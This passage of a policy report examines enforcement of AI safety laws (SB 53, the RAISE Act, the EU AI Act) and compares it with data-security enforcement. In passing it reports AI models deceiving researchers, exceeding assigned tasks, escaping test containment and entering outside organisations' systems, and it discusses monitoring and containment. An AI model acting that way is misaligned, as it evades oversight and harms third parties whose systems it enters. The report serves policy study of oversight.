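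Only California's Attorney General can enforce these duties, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer skips a promised test on three models, the Attorney General might count three violations, or one for every day the models stayed on sale.

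The Attorney General also has to find out about the skipped test. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will instead depend on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

### New York's final version

New York's amended RAISE Act copies most of California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' revenue thresholds as identical. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act left out outside audits and whistleblower protection but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. California gives developers 15 days, according to Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53.

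| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Core duty of large developers | Write, publish and follow a framework | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

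*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new state office with the power to make rules, which may be the most important difference from California's law. Large developers will help pay for the oversight. If the office's power is broad enough, it could specify what a framework must say about thresholds or testing, which California leaves to the developer.

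### The case for promising little

The main criticism of these laws runs as follows:

1. The law punishes a gap between what a developer promises and what it does.
2. A vague promise leaves no gap.
3. The developer writes the promise.
4. A developer therefore does best by promising little.

A developer breaks its framework if it promises outside testers 30 days with a new model and gives them ten, but not if it wrote only that it "may" use outside testers.

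The first premise is true but incomplete, because SB 53 also punishes false statements about risk, whatever the framework contains. If a developer's tests show that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can't tell the public that the model is harmless. It can't stay silent either, because the report it publishes at release must summarise the results.

A violation of a vague promise, such as one to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, would be much easier to prove with an internal message in which the company's own experts call the safeguards insufficient. Without such evidence, the promise looks almost impossible to break. The Attorney General may learn of such a message only from an employee. California protects employees who report violations or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, so an employee who can't tell whether the company has broken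 a vague framework is still protected when reporting such a danger. But the Attorney General can't fine the company under SB 53 for the danger alone.

A developer can cover a required topic without promising anything, so the list of topics limits its freedom less than it might seem to. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, begins its part on outside assessment with "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

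The EU's code of practice requires OpenAI to be more specific, with measurable tiers for four named risks. OpenAI's California framework is also its public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code, so it describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It describes none for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". Because one document serves both purposes, California's Attorney General may be able to enforce tiers that only the EU code required.

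The conclusion also depends on how much a developer could lose by being specific. A $1 million penalty gives a rich company little reason to avoid clear promises, but the risk of being sued for deception gives it a stronger one. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

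The best evidence for the criticism is that the two leading developers keep separate documents for what the law requires and what they aim to do. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would use a new Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework*, but now says it includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Breaking a promise in a voluntary document does not in itself breach SB 53, but lying about it could, because the law's ban on false statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

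### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, gives the company's reasons for the change. Catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, so if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

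Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many readers thought. The policy started from strict safeguards, but a footnote allowed the company to lower them if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from its current safeguards and will adopt much stricter ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Protection against theft of its models by foreign states, for instance, has become a recommendation for the whole industry.

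Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added some duties. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead with them. It also promised a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Williams and Freund at first disliked the update but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that outsiders review the reports only in narrow circumstances.

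The change makes it harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic to its word. Under the old wording, releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would have broken the policy, unless the footnote applied. Now the same release can comply with the policy if Anthropic describes it honestly in the Risk Report.

Two months before the change, Anthropic had written that SB 53 would stop developers from "quietly" abandoning their transparency practices. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment openly, but SB 53 didn't require that openness, because the 30-day rule covers only the compliance framework. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

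The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests in July 2025. The final version, published in August, left out the thresholds.

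The xAI change came before SB 53 became law, so California's penalties can hardly explain it. Anthropic's stated reason is competition, which would push developers towards weaker promises even if nobody could fine them. The risk of fines does give developers a reason to make vague promises, but it is probably not the main cause of the retreat.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

If customers, journalists and investors compared frameworks closely, developers would have a reason to promise more. Two groups have published grades that allow this comparison.

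Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 safety frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "may consider". The median score was 18 percent. A developer that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. No developer scored as high as 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

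The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Safety frameworks were one of the six subjects they graded. The table shows five companies that both groups assessed.

| Developer | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
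| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two columns don't show whether frameworks improved, because the methods differ. Stelling and colleagues checked only whether the text of each framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was any good, so a developer could score well with a threshold set far too high. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

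Public rankings seem to be a weak incentive so far. Anthropic still ranked first in July, five months after it dropped its pause commitment. A ranking changes little when the main competitors weaken their promises at about the same time.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first prominent accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, in case it deceived its developers or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

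OpenAI denied any violation. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

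The system card contains several points against OpenAI:

- OpenAI admits that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.
- It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as enough. Had it applied the same caution to both, it would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.
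- US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours.
- OpenAI concedes that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate if the framework had required safeguards.

OpenAI's reading may be sensible as safety policy, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out sabotage, and the monitoring suggested that this one rarely misbehaved. But SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework as published, even if it meant to write something different. If OpenAI's note changed the rule instead of explaining it, the company also had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and a paragraph in a system card may not meet that requirement.

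The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No finding or penalty is publicly known.

The dispute supports the second premise of the vague-promise argument, because OpenAI could reinterpret even a fairly specific rule. The Midas Project would have a harder time making its case today, because the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI now uses for SB 53, has no rule that ties high cyber capability to safeguards against a misbehaving model.

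### Why OpenAI and Anthropic held models back

Both companies delayed or shelved work on their strongest models in the second half of 2026. If a company would have broken a framework or a law by going ahead, that framework or law is a likely cause of its decision.

OpenAI's framework clearly contributed to the delay of GPT-6 Astra. In August the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI concluded in *Path to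 Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it.

The threshold determined when OpenAI had to add safeguards, but not how good they had to be. In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI decided that its safeguards as a whole "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework contains no refusal rate for checking that judgment. OpenAI also lets its leadership reject the advice of its internal safety group.

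OpenAI also had a reason to slow down that was unrelated to Astra's threshold. In July its agents had broken into another organisation's systems during a test, and the company paused some training for two weeks to make its own systems more secure. SB 53 probably mattered less, because OpenAI's legally binding framework rules out releasing a model with unacceptable risk but covers internal use only "in some cases". California would therefore have found it hard to penalise the company for continuing to train.

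The framework is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a Wall Street Journal report, the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

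The tiers for loss of control in OpenAI's legally binding framework describe what a model is able to do, such as evade monitoring, but set no limit on how often it may deceive people. OpenAI could probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra without clearly violating the framework, so its decision to shelve the model looks more like a judgement based on an internal standard than a legal requirement. The July incident and the lawsuits against the company had also made another failure more damaging. Shelving this version didn't keep OpenAI out of the market for long, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

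Anthropic took longer to slow down. In August it was still insisting that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

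Neither SB 53 nor Anthropic's policy appears to have required this delay, since the company had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier. Anthropic used its judgement at the time and could choose how long the delay would last. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The old policy would have required a pause to last until adequate safeguards were in place, unless Anthropic had used the exception in the footnote.

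## Reasonable security: what two decades of data-breach enforcement show

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, so nobody can yet say how closely an authority will examine a developer's safety measures. Data security has a much longer enforcement record. Since 2002, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has acted against companies that failed to protect personal data. European authorities have enforced a similar duty under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018. Neither the US law nor the GDPR sets a limit on stolen records or a minimum password length, but both have led to many decisions about particular failures.

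### How the FTC built a standard case by case

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices and doesn't mention computers. The agency's first data security case concerned the drug company Eli Lilly. The company had promised privacy to people who signed up for reminders to take Prozac, then revealed 669 of their email addresses in a group message. The early cases relied on broken promises like this one, according to the digital rights group CDT (2017). From 2005 the FTC also treated poor security as unfair, whatever the company had promised.

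A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. The FTC usually applies this test after a breach. It investigates and files a complaint that lists the company's failures. The company nearly always settles, typically without admitting fault, and accepts an order that lasts 20 years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can seek a penalty for each later violation of the order. Other companies' lawyers read the complaint to learn what to avoid.

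In 2012, for example, the FTC acted against EPN, a debt collector whose chief operating officer had installed a file-sharing program on her computer and exposed the files of 3,800 people. The FTC alleged that EPN had no security plan, didn't train its staff and failed to detect unauthorised access. A competitor could tell from the complaint that omitting all three was dangerous, but not whether training alone would have been enough.

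The FTC (2014) announced its 50th data security settlement in January 2014, and by the end of 2023 it had counted 89 cases. Few companies contested these cases, so courts rarely tested the FTC's method. Two appeals tested different stages of it.

### Wyndham and fair notice

Fair notice is the principle that a person must be able to know what the law requires before being punished for breaking it. The hotel company Wyndham relied on this principle before the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015).

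Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text, and at least one hotel's system had "micros" as both its username and its password. Another hotel's system had gone more than three years without a security update. After the first attack, Wyndham didn't check its network for the malware involved, and the hackers used it again.

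Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required. It said companies had to be able to know the FTC's rules with "ascertainable certainty", a demanding standard that courts use when they defer to an agency's interpretation of the law. But Wyndham had also insisted seven times that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. The court therefore interpreted the statute itself and held that Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so this lower standard has probably become the usual one.

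A civil law on business conduct fails the lower standard only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". The Third Circuit found that the unfairness test gave companies notice that they had to weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of better security, much as in the Hand formula. Some cases would be close, but the Constitution doesn't entitle a company to a rule without close cases. A company has fair notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

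Wyndham's case was not close on the facts alleged. The FTC accused it of having no firewalls at critical points, not just weak ones, and after the second attack the company could hardly have thought its security was adequate. The FTC had also published a security guide in 2007 that advised against many of the alleged practices. A year earlier it had filed a complaint against CardSystems, a payment processor, and every allegation in that complaint closely matched one in Wyndham's case.

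The judges agreed with Wyndham that settlement orders were "of little use" for learning what the law required, because the orders contain no admission of liability and concern future conduct. They also thought it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to have read the FTC's complaints, but Wyndham hadn't claimed to be unaware of the complaints.

The court assumed that the FTC's allegations were true and didn't decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair. The company settled four months later without paying a fine. The settlement gave Wyndham a specific standard, but only after three breaches and a lawsuit. Its security programme for card data would count as adequate if it passed an annual audit against the payment card industry's own standard.

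### LabMD and the order that named no conduct

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, won the other appeal. In 2005, against company policy, someone installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer. She had set her documents folder to be shared, which later exposed a file of data on 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes. Tiversa, a security firm, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

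An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case against LabMD because the FTC had not proved that consumers were injured or likely to be. In 2016 the FTC's commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, which cancelled the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018).

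The judges imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order. The FTC tells a court that LabMD's security programme lacks a measure, x. LabMD calls an expert who testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC calls an equally qualified expert who disagrees. The order doesn't mention x, so the judge can't tell which expert has read it correctly. The FTC needs clear and convincing evidence of a violation, so it loses. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could return to demand y and then z, and the judge would end up managing LabMD's business.

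The problem in the judges' example seems less serious in negligence cases, even though juries there also choose between disagreeing experts. A negligence verdict normally requires the defendant to pay for past harm, whereas an order governs a company's future conduct, and in 2018 a violation could cost LabMD up to $41,484 a day. The Eleventh Circuit thought a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce.

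The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security was unfair, so its ruling is compatible with *Wyndham*. An authority can accuse a company of breaching a general duty, but an order to change must specify what the company has to do.

The same problem could arise in Florida's suit against OpenAI. An order barring minors from ChatGPT would be clear, but an order not to build new models without "independent guardrails" would be much harder to enforce unless it specified the guardrails. The *LabMD* ruling doesn't bind the state court hearing the case, but OpenAI can cite its reasoning.

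### More specific orders

The FTC changed its data security orders after losing to LabMD. *New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020), by the agency's head of consumer protection, describes the changes in seven orders from 2019. These orders still required a general security programme, but they added specific safeguards, such as yearly staff training, encryption and a system for installing software updates, to address the failures in each complaint.

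The new orders also made it harder for a company to claim compliance without evidence. Outside assessors had to base their conclusions on samples, interviews and documents, and every two years the FTC could reject the assessor. A senior officer had to certify compliance annually. These duties are easy to verify, even where the quality of the security is disputed.

Sperry (2020) objected in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* that the changes dealt with only a small part of the problem. The changes made the orders clearer for companies that had already settled, but a company without an order still had to infer its duties from accusations against others.

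Specific orders can also become outdated. The FTC's 2013 complaint against LabMD criticised the company for several failures, including not making employees change their passwords periodically. Four years later, NIST advised organisations against requiring such changes because people respond by choosing weaker passwords. An order requiring periodic changes for 20 years would have made security worse. According to *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (DFRLab, Atlantic Council, 2024), even the newer orders combine general and specific duties so that they still apply as technology changes.

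### Europe puts the burden of proof on the company

Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations that handle personal data to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". They must consider the state of the art, the cost of security measures, the kind of data processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm. The article lists measures to use where appropriate, including encryption, the ability to restore lost data, and regular testing. It doesn't specify how strong the encryption must be or how often to test.

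The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted the article in a case about Bulgaria's tax agency. In 2019 hackers published the agency's data on more than 6 million people. One of those people sued the agency for about €510, because she feared someone might misuse her data to blackmail or even kidnap her. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU who had to prove what.

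In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the CJEU held that a breach doesn't by itself prove inadequate security, because the GDPR requires organisations to reduce the risk of breaches, not eliminate it. But the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate. Victims can't see inside its systems, so they would rarely succeed if they had to prove the measures were inadequate.

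National courts must first identify the risks, with their likelihood and possible consequences, and then examine whether the organisation's security measures were appropriate to those risks. They must look at how the organisation applied the measures and what effect they had, so good intentions and a written policy are not enough. A court does not always have to order an expert's report, and it must not treat one as automatically decisive.

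The tax agency also argued that it wasn't responsible for an attack by outsiders. The CJEU ruled that an outside attack isn't an automatic defence, but an organisation can avoid liability by proving that its own failings didn't cause the damage. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Cybercrime* (2023), adds that fear of misuse can itself count as damage.

The two experts in the *LabMD* example would produce the opposite result in a European damages claim. If the judge couldn't decide whether x was necessary, the company would lose, because it has to prove that its security was appropriate without x. The cases also differ in that one concerns the violation of an order and the other compensation. But the burden of proof can decide a close case, as it can in California's product liability law.

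### Three fines

Fines show which failures regulators consider serious. In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €91 million for storing some users' passwords in readable form. Meta had also failed to notify the authority of the problem in time or document it properly.

In October 2025 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million under the UK GDPR for a breach that affected 6.6 million people. An alert went off within ten minutes of the attacker getting in. Capita's target was to respond within an hour, but it took 58 hours to isolate the infected computer. Its security team was understaffed, and testers had warned at least three times about the weakness that let the attacker move through its network.

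In January 2026 France's data protection authority fined the telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile a total of €42 million after an attacker reached data on 24 million customer contracts. The authority found that the login procedure for remote access was too weak and that systems for detecting unusual activity didn't work well enough. It also criticised the companies for telling customers too little about the breach.

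Like Ofcom in the AVS case, these authorities didn't have to define the minimum. Capita's regulator didn't need to decide whether a two-hour response would have been acceptable, because Capita took 58 hours, far longer than its own target.

### Whether the sources agree on a common standard

In *The Duty of Data Security*, McGeveran (2019) dismisses as "balderdash" companies' long-standing complaint that "reasonable security" is unknowable. He examined 14 sets of American security requirements. Seven came from the law, including industry-specific rules, consumer protection law and state regulations. The other seven came from the private sector, such as industry standards, professional certifications and contracts.

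McGeveran found that data-security standards had converged. They call for a company to match its precautions to its risks and resources, run a system for managing security, build certain technical protections into its network, and avoid a set of widely recognised worst practices. He accepts that meeting these standards takes expertise, but compares it to flying an aeroplane, which is difficult even though the instructions are clear.

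He selected sources he considered typical and says he could have chosen others. His study therefore describes the mainstream well but is a weaker test of how far the outliers disagree. Two sources can also share a principle and still require different things of the same company. For example, both might call for "appropriate" access controls, but only one might accept passwords without a second check.

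Hurwitz's *Response to McGeveran's The Duty of Data Security* draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. He argues that a duty that depends so heavily on each company's circumstances is in effect subjective and offers no clarity. Tschider, in *Locking Down "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Duty*, also thinks that even companies that regularly analyse their risks may not know what a court will consider reasonable.

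McGeveran is more convincing about the worst practices than about the rest of the standard. Hardly any expert would defend leaving a default password in place, but experts can easily disagree about how much a medium-sized hospital should spend on monitoring. Some states have tried to reduce that uncertainty. Ohio limits companies' liability after a breach if they have invested in one of several listed security standards (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023).

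### The recurring grounds of fault

Most of the American cases ended in settlements, so their facts are largely allegations. But the same four failures recur on both sides of the Atlantic.

The most common failure in data-breach cases is not making a known, cheap fix. The credit agency Equifax left a flaw open for two months after a free software patch became available, and hackers took data on 143 million people. Judging such cases doesn't require a precise estimate of risk. If better passwords and firewalls had cost the hotel company Wyndham $100,000, they would have been worth buying even if they had cut the chance of its $10.6 million in fraud by only one percentage point.

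A company is in a worse position if it was warned before a breach, because the warning shows that it knew of the danger and often how to fix it. In December 2025 the FTC announced a case against Illuminate Education, a school software company. A hacker had reached data on 10 million students using the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier. According to the FTC, a contractor had told the company about weaknesses in its security almost two years before the breach.

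Broken promises were the FTC's original ground for enforcement and remain the easiest to prove. *FTC enforcement of data protection* (Dissent, 2009) lists five types of case, the first of which is companies that claimed strong security but lacked the basics. A false promise can also help prove unfairness. For example, Wyndham's privacy policy said it used "industry standard practices", so customers had no reason to avoid its hotels.

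Missing records make the other failures harder to disprove. Wyndham had no adequate list of the computers on its network and couldn't trace the source of at least one attack. LabMD didn't properly review its activity logs, so it never noticed LimeWire. Under the GDPR, an organisation with good security may still lose if its records are too poor to prove it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

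These grounds already appear in disputes about AI. The families suing OpenAI say it ignored internal warnings and left available safeguards unused, and the Midas Project accused it of breaking its published framework. Data-breach enforcement is therefore a fairly good guide to what courts and regulators will look for when chatbots cause ordinary harms.

Data-breach enforcement is a much poorer guide to severe harms from AI. Hackers reuse the same methods against thousands of companies, and breach notification laws make many of the breaches public, so security experts can see which attacks succeed and test whether a fix stops them. A software patch usually closes the flaw it was written for. By contrast, nobody has a series of AI-assisted biological attacks to learn from, and a safeguard that stops today's model from misleading its developers may fail on a more capable one.

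Warnings are also less useful without a known fix. When testers told Capita about a weakness, the company could have corrected it. When a researcher warns that a model might escape human control, the only reliable response may be to delay or withhold the model, which costs far more than a patch. A court would have to decide whether the warning was credible enough to justify that cost, with few past cases for comparison.

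Promises and records are still useful because an authority can check them without knowing which safeguards work. But they prove little about safety if the tests measure the wrong thing.

The burden of proof would also matter much more for severe AI risks than in data security, where it mostly matters in close cases, because almost every case could be close. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. A hospital software company can do so with test results from thousands of patients. The developer of a frontier model might never be able to prove that its safeguards against an unprecedented catastrophe are adequate, so a duty that required this proof could work like a ban. If the authority instead had to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, it might also never succeed, and the developer could do almost anything.

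## Appropriate measures: the first EU inquiries into frontier AI developers

The EU's AI Office now has to judge whether frontier developers take adequate precautions against severe risks, and most of what it knows comes from the developers. It sent its first formal questions in August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments over the summer. An OpenAI agent left its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September Google disclosed a similar incident involving three companies.

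### What Article 55 requires and what the AI Office can do

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk four duties:

- test the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks in the EU, including risks that stem from the model's development
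- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

The Act's preamble adds that providers should take "appropriate measures along the entire model's lifecycle". Neither the article nor the preamble gives a figure for "adequate" or "appropriate".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for how the AI Office evaluates models and imposes fines. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Office gained its enforcement powers.

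| Power | When the AI Office can use it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | To check whether a provider complies | Documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluate a model | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, if necessary including its source code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Require mitigation | If an evaluation raises serious, substantiated concern about a systemic risk | New or stronger safeguards |
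| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate | The provider limits or ends access to the model |
| Interim measures | If there seems to be a breach and a risk of serious damage makes the case urgent | Can include blocking a release before formal proceedings begin |
| Fine | After an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

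Evaluators can demand the same access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging of their activity, so that it can't follow their tests. A provider has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings.

A company can also be fined for obstruction alone. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, gives refusing an information request, giving misleading answers and blocking an evaluation as examples. As in Ofcom's cases, such failures are easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard.

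### The requests in order

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies about copyright but had put the safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. She did not name them.

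The safety questions covered three topics:

- security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, and how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model
- outside evaluation, including how much access evaluators get and what developers do with their advice
- monitoring of how people use a model after its release

By 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Neither account specifies what was missing. A formal request adds the risk of a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if a company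 sends the same documents again.

The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October and later contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the Office asked the two companies about every time a model had breached containment. It also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a November report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission also wants to know whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

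These requests are not yet formal proceedings for a fine, and no finding against either company is publicly known. OpenAI might also argue that a fine for conduct that ended before 2 August would be retroactive. Its agent entered Hugging Face's systems in July, when Article 55 already applied but the AI Office couldn't enforce it. That defence would not cover poor practices that continued after 2 August, so the question about what the companies have changed may matter more than the one about what happened.

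### What the questions suggest about appropriate effort

The AI Office hasn't published a standard for appropriate measures against loss of control. Its questions give some indication of what it expects, though a regulator can ask about a practice without requiring it.

The Office probably expects a developer to contain a model before testing what it can do, and to strengthen the containment as the model becomes more capable. It seems to want outside evaluators to have enough access to find problems, and developers to act on the findings. A developer that gave evaluators full access and then ignored their report would have a poor answer on the second topic. The question about changes since the incidents suggests that the Office would judge a second escape more severely than the first. The question about monitoring may mean that the Office thinks developers should keep their models easy to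 monitor even if that makes them less capable, or the Office may only be collecting facts.

When the Office asks for all containment breaches, it assumes that developers can detect and count them. But a low count may only mean that a developer didn't look. Suppose one company checks all of its 100,000 test runs and finds six breaches. Another has the same number of runs and the same breach rate but checks only 1 percent of its runs, so it has about a 94 percent chance of finding no breaches. The Office would need to know how each company searched before it could compare the counts.

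How strong containment must be depends partly on what went wrong. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release on a brief by this 40-expert UN body, gives two explanations of the Hugging Face incident. The first is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The second, which the panel considers graver, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

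If the cause was poor security, the case resembles a data breach in which a company failed to fix a known flaw. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), 420 scientists recommend that developers initially keep models with hacking skills disconnected from the internet by default. This precaution is well understood, and a developer that didn't take it would have to explain why its test needed a connection. Some tests do need one, because an agent that will work online may behave differently offline.

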